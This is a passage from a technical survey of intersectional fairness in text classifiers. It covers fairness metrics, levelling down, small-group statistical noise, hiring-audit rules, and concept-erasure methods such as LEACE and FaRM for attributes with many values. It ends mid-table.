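The table of scores applies the ratio only to recognised surgeons. Including missed surgeons moves A ahead of B. A misses 20% of surgeons in its best-served groups and 35% of women of colour, a ratio of 1.75, while B misses 10% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 2.4. The scores become 0.56 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.29 for C. When TPRs are high, a small relative difference between them can mean a large relative difference between miss rates.

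Foulds and colleagues also object to treating the true labels as a neutral standard, which comparing TPRs does. They give the example of a classifier that predicts students' academic performance for college admissions. Poverty, racism and bullying can lower a student's grades, so a classifier that accurately predicts grades reproduces the effects of these disadvantages. They therefore compare how often each group gets a positive outcome, and regard equal rates as a reasonable default unless a difference has a legitimate explanation. This argument is strongest when a label measures achievement under unequal conditions. It is weaker for the professions in Bias in Bios, because a woman who is a surgeon has already overcome whatever obstacles she faced, and the classifier only has to recognise her profession.

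For data that already contain disparities, Foulds and colleagues offer a second measure, bias amplification, which counts only the bias the algorithm adds.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise the habit of defining fairness only as a small gap between groups. A developer can shrink the gap by levelling down, which means making the classifier worse for the group it serves best, or even for everyone, without making it better for any group.

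Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *How to Capture Intersectional Fairness*, illustrate how differential fairness can reward it. Call their two classifiers D and E:

| Classifier | Worst group's TPR | Best group's TPR | Differential fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

D scores better than E on differential fairness. Yet even E's worst group has a higher TPR than D's best group, so replacing E with D would harm every group. D's advantage is even larger under the original definition, which also counts missed cases, with scores of 0.22 for D and 1.95 for E.

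A smaller ratio can come about in very different ways. Maheshwari and colleagues' slides for *Fair Without Leveling Down* start from a classifier whose false positive rates range from 0.20 to 0.40 and list four changes:

| Change | Best group's rate | Worst group's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Help the worst group only | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Help the worst group and harm the best | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
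| Help both | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Harm both | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

All four improve the score, but helping both groups improves it no more than helping only one, and the score is best when the best-off group is made worse off. Adding the same amount to every false positive rate also always reduces the ratio. For example, adding 0.1 to rates of 0.01 and 0.02 reduces their ratio from 2 to 1.09.

In their experiments, Maheshwari and colleagues count a method as levelling down if either the best or the worst group does worse than it would without debiasing. This broad definition includes methods that slightly hurt the best group but greatly help the worst, which many people would consider a fair trade.

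Levelling down also happens with real text. Zhu and colleagues tested four debiasing methods on Bias in Bios. A method designed to equalise TPRs reduced the root-mean-square gap the most, from 15.65 to 11.98 points, but lowered the TPR by about seven points for both women and men. A method that removes gender information from the representation reduced the gap almost as much, to 12.11 points, and lowered each gender's TPR by less than two points. The other two methods barely changed either TPR, but one of them hardly reduced the gap. These TPR changes are averages over all professions, so the TPR may still have risen for women or men in some professions.

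Overall accuracy can hide drops in performance. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that most people may belong to neither the best nor the worst group, so performance on those two groups can fall a lot while overall accuracy hardly changes. If positive cases are rare, accuracy also depends mostly on the negative ones, so a fall in the true positive rate (TPR) has little effect on it.

Zhu and colleagues propose two conditions for a successful method. Performance must not fall for the group where it was lower, and the gap between the groups must shrink substantially. A stricter version also forbids any loss for the other group. When they applied these conditions to each profession separately, none of the four methods met even the basic version in more than half of the cases.

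### Can one score combine equality and performance?

Maheshwari and colleagues propose α-intersectional fairness, which combines the performance of the worst group with a comparison between the best and the worst. For TPRs, the formula is

$$I_\alpha = \alpha\,(1-T_{\text{worst}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1-T_{\text{best}}}{1-T_{\text{worst}}}$$

A lower score is meant to indicate a fairer classifier. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where only the comparison counts, to 1, where only the worst group's miss rate counts. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend plotting the score for all values of $\alpha$, and they use 0.5 when there is no reason to choose another value. They acknowledge that letting users choose $\alpha$ makes abuse possible.

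They also write that $\alpha=0$ ranks classifiers in the same order as differential fairness, and the conference version of the paper, *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023), presents the definition as a generalisation of differential fairness. The formula above does not produce the same ranking. Its second term is the best group's miss rate divided by the worst group's, which is 1 when the rates are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart, so a larger gap makes the score look fairer. The term is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80, for D and 0.05/0.35, or 0.14, for E. At $\alpha=0$ the formula therefore ranks E as fairer than D, the reverse of differential fairness.

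Subtracting the second term from 1 would correct its direction. D would then score better when $\alpha$ is below about 0.81, and E when it is above. Maheshwari and colleagues give the same turning point, so they probably intended the corrected formula.

Their published results, however, match the uncorrected formula. On the hate speech tweets, a classifier without debiasing had TPRs of 0.96 for the best group and 0.77 for the worst. With $\alpha=0.5$, the uncorrected formula gives 0.20, the score they report, while the corrected one gives 0.53.

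*Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2024) also uses the uncorrected definition, which affects one of its comparisons. In one test on the hate speech tweets, a classifier trained with synthetic data had false positive rates between 0.06 and 0.36, while one that used a representation with group information removed had rates between 0.08 and 0.26. The second classifier was less accurate overall, but it had a lower worst-group rate and a better differential fairness score (0.22 against 0.38). Its α-intersectional score was still slightly worse (0.29 against 0.27).

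Even with the direction corrected, the second term can rank classifiers differently from Maheshwari and colleagues' version of differential fairness at $\alpha=0$, because it compares miss rates and theirs compares TPRs. The corrected term ranks classifier A (0.43) ahead of B (0.58), while differential fairness ranks B ahead of A. At $\alpha=0.5$, the corrected formula would also rank D (0.35) ahead of E (0.60), rewarding the levelling down it is meant to expose.

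None of this weakens the evidence for levelling down in their experiments, because they also report the best and worst groups' rates separately. Readers can compare those rates with the rates before debiasing without choosing a value of $\alpha$.

### When is a low rate just chance?

All these scores use measured rates, and in a small group chance can move a measured rate a long way. Suppose a classifier has a true TPR of 0.8 for each of 60 separate groups, and the test data contain ten positive cases from each. The probability that it recognises five or fewer of the ten in a particular group is

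$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{10-k} \approx 0.0328$$

The probability that this happens in at least one of the 60 groups is $1-(1-0.0328)^{60}$, or about 86%. On average, the classifier will also recognise all ten cases in about six groups. The measured TPRs will therefore usually range from 0.5 or less up to 1, and a perfectly fair classifier will get a differential fairness score of at least 0.69. The average violation will be close to 0.1. With 100 positive cases per group, the best and worst measured TPRs will still typically differ by nearly 0.2.

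Real test sets contain groups this small. According to *Leveling up in Intersectional Fairness*, the smallest group in the hate speech data has 300 tweets, while the largest has more than 6,000. Maheshwari and colleagues reserve 5,032 of about 32,000 tweets for testing. If they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the smallest would contribute roughly 50 test tweets, perhaps 20 of them hateful.

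The same uncertainty makes it hard to check a rule that debiasing must not harm any group. Among 60 small groups, some will almost certainly appear to do worse after debiasing, even if their true TPRs have not changed.

#### Smoothing and the bootstrap

Smoothing adds a few imaginary cases to each group before calculating its rate. If a classifier recognises $k$ of $n$ positive cases, adding one success and one failure changes the estimate from $k/n$ to $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Ten out of ten becomes 0.92, and zero out of ten becomes 0.08. This keeps the differential fairness score finite by preventing division by zero when a group has no successes. It does little about ordinary noise; for example, the estimate for a group with five out of ten stays at 0.5.

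The bootstrap draws many new datasets from the original one, repeating some cases and leaving out others, to estimate how much a result might vary. Maheshwari and colleagues draw 1,000 such datasets, calculate smoothed rates in each and average the results. The spread of the 1,000 results roughly indicates the uncertainty, but averaging them does not add information about a small group. If the classifier recognised all ten positive cases in such a group, it also recognises every positive case in every resample, so without smoothing the bootstrap would estimate the uncertainty as zero.

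#### Pooling across groups

Another approach uses what is known about other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. A simple version adds $m$ imaginary cases with the overall success rate $p$:

$$\hat{T}_g = \frac{k+mp}{n+m}$$

With $m=10$ and $p=0.8$, a group with five successes out of ten gets an estimate of $13/20$, or 0.65, and a group with ten out of ten gets 0.90. A group with 500 successes out of 1,000 stays close to 0.5, because ten imaginary cases hardly matter next to 1,000 real ones. Statisticians can estimate a suitable $m$ from how much the groups vary. If the groups vary no more than chance would explain, $m$ should be large.

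More elaborate models predict a group's rate from the broader groups it belongs to, for instance by combining an effect of gender with an effect of race. Such models can hide fairness gerrymandering. In the surgeon example, where TPRs are 0.9 or 0.7 depending on the combination of gender and race, neither attribute has an effect on its own, so the model would predict 0.8 for all four groups. It would pull the estimates for small groups towards 0.8, reducing the difference that an intersectional audit is meant to find. Including an effect of the combination helps, but only if there are enough data to estimate it.

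#### Tests that adapt to group size

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, test whether chance could plausibly explain the gap between a group's rate of favourable decisions and the rate for everyone else. This statistical test replaces a fixed limit on the gap.

The procedure first counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which divides the measured difference by its estimated standard error and assumes the result follows a bell curve. If any count is smaller, it uses Bayesian inference, which starts by treating all combinations of the four underlying proportions as equally likely, updates those probabilities using the counts, and simulates many plausible values of the difference. If the central 95% of these values excludes zero, the procedure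 reports a violation.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how many members of a group of ten must get an unfavourable decision before the test finds that the group is at a disadvantage. The number is six if 30% of the whole population gets an unfavourable decision, eight at 40%, and nine at 50%. At 90%, no group with fewer than 35 members can provide enough evidence, so a recruiter who rejects 90% of applicants could reject every member of a group of 34 without failing the test.

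A group may pass a significance test only because it is too small for the test to detect a problem. In very large groups, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. An auditor therefore needs to report the size of the difference and its uncertainty along with the test result.

Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a fairly treated group, an auditor who tests 60 such groups should expect about three false alarms. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests is a simple correction, but it makes real unfairness in small groups even harder to detect.

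In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues more generally against comparing a single number with a fixed threshold, because this raises false alarms about small groups and misses significant disparities in large ones. For TPRs, the relevant size is the number of truly positive cases in a group, so a group with thousands of harmless tweets and ten hateful ones is still small.

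### What do official rules ask for?

The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a differential fairness score of 0.22. The rule does not mention combinations of these groups.

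The threshold is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The threshold applies to the ratio between rates, but Ferrara and colleagues treat it as a difference of 0.2. If an employer selects 10% of men and 5% of women, the difference is only 0.05, but the ratio is 0.5, far below four fifths.

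The rule compares rates of favourable outcomes, which makes it a poor guide for some text classifiers. Suppose a hate speech filter wrongly flags 5% of one group's harmless tweets and 10% of another's. The shares left unflagged are 95% and 90%, a ratio of 0.95, so the filter easily passes even though the second group's harmless tweets are twice as likely to be flagged.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an annual independent audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, the auditor compares categories separately by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. With two categories for sex and seven for race and ethnicity, there are 14 combinations. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest rate in that comparison. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each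 category that scores above the median. The employer has to publish the results, but the rules set no minimum ratio.

Both rules compare selection rates, so they can miss a difference in TPRs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified for a job, and a tool selects 40 people from each group. All 40 of the selected men are qualified, but only 25 of the selected women are. The selection rate is 0.4 for both groups, but the TPR is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women.

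The New York rules also let an auditor leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must explain why and still report the category's number of applicants and selection rate. A fixed percentage is a crude way to deal with chance because it ignores the number of people in a category. With 500 applicants, the auditor must include a category of ten people, but with a million, the auditor could leave out a category of 19,000. In the example with 60 equal groups, each has 1.7% of the data, so the rule would let an auditor leave out all of them.

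## Can an attribute with many values be erased from the representation?

If a representation contains no information about race, a classifier that uses it must give every racial group each outcome at the same rate. Concept erasure tries to change the representation so that the protected attribute cannot be predicted from it. For two genders, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed one direction from the representation. A small example shows why removing one direction is not enough for an attribute with three values.

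Suppose each text's representation has two numbers. Texts about men average (1, 0), texts about women (−1, 0) and texts about non-binary people (0, 1). The direction from women to men is the horizontal axis, and removing it sets the first number to 0. Texts about men and texts about women now both average (0, 0), but texts about non-binary people still average (0, 1), and a classifier can pick them out as easily as before.

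Hiding all three groups means removing the vertical direction too. The averages of $k$ groups differ along at most $k-1$ directions, because subtracting the first average from each of the others gives $k-1$ vectors, and the difference between any two averages is a combination of these. Fewer can be enough: if non-binary people averaged (0, 0) in the original representation, all three averages would lie on one line, and only the direction of that line would have to be removed.

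### More than two words in a set

Manzini and colleagues extended the method for debiasing word embeddings to race and religion by allowing more than two words in each set, such as one word for each of three religions. They subtract the set's average vector from each word's vector, pool the differences from all the sets, and apply principal component analysis. The leading components form a "bias subspace", which can have several dimensions. They then remove each neutral word vector's projection onto this subspace.

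The equalising step changes in the same way. Let $w_B$ be the part of a word's vector inside the subspace, $\mu_B$ the same part of the set's average, and $\nu$ the rest of that average. The new vector is

$$w' = \nu + \sqrt{1-\lVert \nu\rVert^2}\;\frac{w_B-\mu_B}{\lVert w_B-\mu_B\rVert}$$

Each word keeps its own direction inside the subspace, so three words can stay distinct if the subspace has at least two dimensions. Neutral words are then equally close to all three.

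Manzini and colleagues computed embeddings from about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States. They studied three racial groups (Caucasian, African American and Asian American) and three religions (Christianity, Judaism and Islam). To measure bias, they averaged the cosine distance over all pairs of a word for a group and a word that should be unrelated to the groups, such as "violent". This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones. A score closer to 1 is meant to indicate less bias.

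| Attribute | Before | Components removed | Components reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

The last column shows results for a gentler version, which shrinks the components instead of deleting them. All the scores moved towards 1, and all the changes were statistically significant, with the weakest evidence for removing racial components ($p = 0.03$).

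However, an average distance is a poor measure of unequal treatment. If "mosque" is at a distance of 0.7 from "violent" and "church" is at 1.3, the average is a perfect 1.0. If both are at 0.7, the score is worse, even though both words are equally close to "violent". Manzini and colleagues also tested the embeddings on three standard language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, and found mostly small changes. These tests show that the embeddings remained useful, but not that a classifier's error rates would be more equal across races or religions.

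The clustering that Gonen and Goldberg found after gender debiasing also appeared here. Words strongly associated with one group before debiasing still tended to have neighbours with the same association afterwards. Enlarging the bias subspace weakened this pattern, as one would expect if the word sets capture only some of the directions in which the groups differ.

### Letting a classifier find the directions

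Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses labelled examples instead of the word sets. It trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, with a separate set of weights for each group if there are more than two. It then projects every representation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which all these sums are zero. That classifier can no longer predict the attribute, but a new one may do so using other directions, so the method repeats both steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Lalor and colleagues used it to remove gender from GloVe embeddings.

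Subramanian and colleagues extended the method to several attributes at once. In each round, they train a classifier for every group, stack the weights and remove every direction that any classifier uses. For the 80 partial crossings in the hate speech tweets, each round removes 80 dimensions. After four rounds, the representation had lost up to 320 dimensions, and the hate speech classifier had become much less effective.

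To fix this, they removed only the principal component of the stacked weights in each round, and performance then declined much more gradually. The next table gives results on the test tweets when they allowed a loss of up to 10% in the F-score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The violations are for TPRs across all 80 groups.

| Groups used for erasure | F-score | Largest violation | Average violation |
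|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 |
| Independent groups | 0.732 | 0.242 | 0.076 |
| Fully crossed groups | 0.736 | 0.258 | 0.064 |
| All partial crossings | 0.737 | 0.199 | 0.054 |

Including the intersectional groups helped here without a further loss of performance, but the advantage was less reliable elsewhere. With an allowed loss of 5%, erasure based on all partial crossings made the largest violation worse than with no erasure, at 0.453, though chance strongly affects the largest of 80 gaps. For nurses and surgeons, the three versions had almost the same average violation (between 0.087 and 0.090, down from 0.100). Training the classifier under explicit fairness constraints generally worked better than any of the three.

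### When does linear erasure succeed?

Nullspace projection stops when the particular classifiers it trains fail to predict the attribute. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) instead proves an exact condition for any number of groups. An attribute is linearly guarded, meaning that no linear predictor of it beats a constant guess, exactly when every group has the same average representation.

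Let $\mu_j$ be the average representation of group $j$ and $\mu$ the overall average. A linear predictor outputs $b + Ax$ for a representation $x$. If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, the average loss within a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average prediction, $b + A\mu_j$. When all the group averages equal $\mu$, this average prediction is $b + A\mu$ for every group, so always predicting $b + A\mu$ does at least as well as the linear predictor.

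For the other half of the proof, suppose the averages differ. The best constant guess gives each group $j$ the probability $p_j$. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights for group $j$ is then

$$p_j(\mu - \mu_j)$$

If $\mu_j$ differs from $\mu$, this slope is not zero. Moving the weights slightly towards $\mu_j - \mu$ reduces the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant guess.

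A linear transformation can therefore erase the attribute only if it sends every vector $\mu_j - \mu$ to zero. These $k$ vectors add up to zero when weighted by the groups' shares, so at most $k-1$ of them are linearly independent, as in the example with three genders.

Many transformations meet this condition. The one that Belrose and colleagues derive, also called LEACE, changes the representations as little as possible on average:

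$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

$W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part along the rescaled differences between groups, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original representation.

The rescaling matters when the numbers in a representation are correlated. Suppose the representation is $(a+n,\ n)$, where $a$ is 1 for men and −1 for women, and $n$ is unrelated information that averages zero. The group averages differ only in the first number. Setting that number to zero gives $(0, n)$, which removes $n$ from it along with $a$. LEACE uses the second number to calculate how much of the first comes from $n$, and returns $(n, n)$, which removes only $a$.

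In a test with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions of a BERT representation. After nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. Parts of speech are not a protected attribute, but the test shows that LEACE works with many values.

Belrose and colleagues tested fairness using the two gender labels in Bias in Bios. LEACE reduced the root-mean-square TPR gap from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the altered representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose back to 15.8 points, so most of the original gap remained despite perfect linear erasure of gender.

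### Equal averages can hide different groups

Linear guardedness makes the average score of any linear classifier equal across groups, but the classifier's decisions can still differ between groups. Suppose the representation is a single number $x$, which is 0 for every man, 1 for half of the women and −1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so gender is linearly guarded. Suppose also that a linear classifier gives "surgeon" the score $x$, "teacher" the score 0.5 and "nurse" the score $-x$, then picks the profession with the highest score. It labels every man a teacher and every woman a surgeon or a nurse.

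Such a classifier's output probabilities also reveal gender. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, "teacher" gets about 45% for men and 35% for women, so a second linear classifier given only these probabilities can tell men and women apart perfectly. Belrose and colleagues mention this kind of leak, citing earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues. So erasing an attribute from the input of a multiclass classifier does not guarantee that its output is safe to pass on.

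A neural network can use the same patterns directly. In *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022), a small neural network predicted gender from BERT representations of the biographies with 99.6% accuracy. After nullspace projection it still reached 94.9%, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender.

#### Four ways to remove nonlinear traces

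Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's own method, FaRM, uses a quantity from the theory of data compression. The rate-distortion function estimates how many bits per vector it takes to store a set of vectors to a given precision $\epsilon$. For $n$ vectors with $d$ numbers each, stored as the rows of a matrix $Z$, it is

$$R(Z) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}Z^{\top}Z\right)$$

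FaRM trains a neural network to make the vectors within each protected group as varied as possible, measured by the number of bits needed to encode them, so that members of a group no longer have much in common. When the aim is to preserve a particular task, it also keeps the whole set of vectors compact, which pushes the groups to overlap. The training objective is defined for any number of groups.

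The compression measure can miss differences between groups because $Z^{\top}Z$ stays the same when every vector in a group changes sign. If all men had the vector $v$ and all women $-v$, the task-specific version would give the same score as if the two groups were perfectly mixed. A good value of the training objective therefore does not prove that the attribute is gone, which has to be tested by trying to predict the attribute from the representation.

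Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, match the groups' entire distributions instead. Their method looks for a projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar vectors are within two groups with how similar they are between them. With a suitable measure of similarity, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For $K$ groups, the method adds up the discrepancies for all pairs:

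$$\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_i, P_j)$$

The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and so can accept weaker erasure in exchange for more useful representations. The method works better if LEACE first removes the $K-1$ directions in which the averages differ.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that minimises a general measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. This measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, detects correlation between any smooth function of the representation and any smooth function of the attribute. Obliviator removes the dependence gradually, and after each step it rearranges the representation to make the remaining useful information easier to preserve. On versions of BERT trained further for the task, the best competing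 methods left the attribute predictable at 12 to 14 points above chance, while Obliviator reduced its predictability to near chance.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses the same measure of dependence but preserves information differently. One neural network, the encoder, compresses the original representation into a new one, and a second, the decoder, has to reconstruct the original from the new representation and the person's group label. Because the decoder receives the label, the new representation can omit the group without making reconstruction harder. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the new representation is independent of the attribute, it keeps as much of the original information as any representation independent of the attribute could.

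These are the published results for removing gender from BERT representations of the biographies. Chance accuracy is about 54% for gender, and always guessing the most common profession is right for about a third of the biographies.

| Method | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Nullspace projection | 94.9% | 77.8% |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 55.8% |
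| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The figures come from different papers, whose data splits and test classifiers vary somewhat, so small differences mean little. But profession accuracy after gender has been made nearly unpredictable has clearly improved, from about 56% in 2022 to about 74% in October 2026. How much accuracy is lost also depends on the language model that supplies the representation. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger model than BERT, Simai and colleagues kept 76% accuracy at a similar level of gender leakage. Akbari and colleagues conclude from similar results that much of the loss reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, rather than a fixed link in the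 data.

#### How many values did they test?

None of these four papers erases an attribute of real people that has more than two values. The gender labels in the biographies have two values, and so do the "race" labels in the tweets, which record whether a tweet resembles African-American or Standard American English. Akbari and colleagues tested only these two sets of labels.

Saillenfest and Lemberger come closer by erasing a three-valued "gender" from GloVe word embeddings. After erasure, a neural network classified 36.3% of the words correctly, against 33.3% by chance, using representations with 125 of the original 300 dimensions. But the three classes are words associated with men, words associated with women and neutral words, so the result doesn't show how well the method hides the gender of non-binary people.

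Simai and colleagues tested a four-valued attribute in simulated data. A neural network's accuracy at predicting the attribute stayed near chance (25%), even when the attribute depended heavily on information worth keeping. With 6,000 training examples and four groups of equal size, this test was much easier than one on a dataset with a few large groups and many tiny ones.

With 60 groups, density matching has to compare 1,770 pairs of groups. Rare groups would be particularly difficult. Saillenfest and Lemberger used batches of at least 8,192 texts for gender, and a group that makes up 0.1% of the data would have about eight texts in such a batch. Eight vectors give a very rough estimate of a distribution in hundreds of dimensions.

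### Does erasing each attribute erase their combinations?

It doesn't have to, even if each erasure is perfect. Let $a$ be 1 for men and −1 for women, and let $b$ be 1 for white people and −1 for people of colour. Suppose that the four combinations are equally common, and that the representation is the single number

$$x = ab$$

Among men, $x$ equals $b$, so it is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. Among women it equals $-b$, which has the same distribution. The distribution is also the same for white people and people of colour. So no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can learn anything about gender alone or race alone from $x$, and an eraser that treats the two attributes separately has nothing to remove.

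Yet $x$ is 1 for white men and women of colour, and −1 for white women and men of colour. A classifier that recognises surgeons more often when $x$ is 1 could easily produce TPRs of 0.9 for the first two groups and 0.7 for the other two, as in the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering.

The alternative is joint erasure, which treats each combination as one value of a single large attribute. In the example, the average of $x$ is 1 for two of the combinations and −1 for the other two, so LEACE would remove $x$ entirely. Joint erasure also makes the averages of all the broader groups equal, because each is a weighted average of the combinations' averages.

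For attributes with $k_1, \dots, k_p$ values, the largest number of directions that linear erasure needs to remove is

$$\sum_i (k_i-1) \ \text{ separately}, \qquad \prod_i k_i - 1 \ \text{ jointly}$$

An intermediate option is to erase every pair of attributes but ignore combinations of three or more.

| Attributes | Separately | Every pair | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with 2 values each | 2 | 3 | 3 |
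| Four, with 2 values each | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Three, with 3, 5 and 4 values | 9 | 35 | 59 |

The second row shows that removing 80 dimensions per round from the hate speech representations was excessive. All 80 groups are unions of the 16 fully crossed groups, so once those 16 have the same average representation, all 80 do. Removing 15 well-chosen directions is enough to prevent linear prediction of any of the groups.

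Estimating the average of every combination, including the rare ones, is a bigger obstacle to joint erasure than the number of directions removed, since even 59 are only about 8% of BERT's 768. Suppose a group has 100 texts and each of the 768 numbers has a standard deviation of 1 within the group. Each number in the measured average is typically off by only 0.1, but the whole vector is off by about $\sqrt{768/100}$, or 2.8. If the group's true average differs from the others by 1, most of the measured difference is noise. Erasure then removes a largely arbitrary direction, which may contain useful information, and leaves part of the real difference behind. LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the averages.

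#### What happened with age and gender

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tested FaRM on a classifier that detects whether a tweet mentions another user. The protected attributes were the tweet author's age and gender, each with two values. One version of the method adds a separate term to the training objective for each attribute. The other uses a single term, in which every tweet counts half towards its author's age group and half towards their gender group. Neither version treats the four combinations of age and gender as separate groups.

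They then trained a neural network to predict the authors' attributes from the altered representations. The table shows how many points higher its F-score is than that of always guessing the most common group, along with the F-score on the original task.

| Method | Age | Gender | Combination | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without erasure | 14.9 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 88.6 |
| Adversarial training | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 | 88.6 |
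| FaRM, separate terms | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 87.0 |
| FaRM, combined term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.4 |

Adversarial training removed most of the information about each attribute but left much more about their combination. FaRM removed almost all of both. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi conclude that thoroughly removing several attributes also helps protect intersectional groups. It did in this experiment, but the example of $x = ab$ shows that this isn't guaranteed in general, so anyone who erases attributes separately still needs to test the combinations.

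The experiment also suggests that erasing an attribute does not necessarily make a classifier fairer. The TPR gap between men and women was already small before debiasing, at 1.4 percentage points. It rose to 2.5 points with separate terms, even though gender had become unpredictable, and fell to 0.9 with the combined term. The paper does not compare the TPRs of the four combinations.

### What if the attribute is associated with the task?

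Most surgeons in Bias in Bios are men and most nurses are women. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a two-valued attribute is associated with a two-valued task in this way, linear erasure cannot guard the attribute both overall and within each task class without removing all linear information about the task from the representation.

To see why, suppose that in a dataset of nurses and surgeons, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons. A classifier gives surgeons an average score of 1 and nurses 0, regardless of gender. Men then have an average score of 0.8 and women 0.2. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, so the score has to change. If the difference between surgeons and nurses remains 1 for both genders, the only way to equalise the averages is to add 0.6 to the scores of all women relative to those of men:

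| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Women | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The score no longer predicts gender overall, but it now does among surgeons and among nurses. It also separates the two professions less well, because female nurses now score much closer to male surgeons.

More generally, let $\pi_m$ and $\pi_w$ be the shares of men and women who are surgeons, and $d$ the difference between the average scores of surgeons and nurses. The offset for women has to be

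$$(\pi_m-\pi_w)\,d$$

It is zero only if men and women are equally likely to be surgeons or the score contains no information about the profession. The separation $d$ could also differ between men and women, but then gender would again be visible in at least one profession. He and his colleagues call the information that remains within a task class conditional leakage.

Nonlinear erasure runs into the same conflict. If gender and profession are associated, a representation that is independent of gender but still contains information about profession must reveal gender to someone who knows the profession. This can happen even without an association. In the example of $x = ab$, if $b$ stands for profession instead of race, the representation alone contains no information about gender, but anyone who knows $b$ can work out $a$. Simai and colleagues prove a guarantee that avoids the conflict,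 but only by assuming that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping.

This affects the choice of a fairness measure. Global erasure, which ignores the task, aims for all groups to receive each prediction at the same rate. The TPR gap compares people in the same profession, and a classifier could use conditional leakage to treat them differently. This conflict may help explain why the gap returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier, although they did not test this.

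#### Evidence from tweets and images

In an experiment on tweets, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi varied the association between dialect and sentiment. In the balanced version, half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones were in African-American English. In the most skewed version, the shares were 80% and 20%. Erasing the dialect with FaRM lowered accuracy in predicting sentiment by 0.7 points in the balanced data (from 75.5% to 74.8%) and by 8.4 points in the skewed data (from 71.9% to 63.5%). The skewed version still had a root-mean-square TPR gap of 14 points after erasure, down from 41.

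He and colleagues tested their theory only on images. In their main example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays, and the attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, and of those without, 11% do.

They compared LEACE with a modified version that equalises the group averages within each task class rather than overall. They report the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

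| | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
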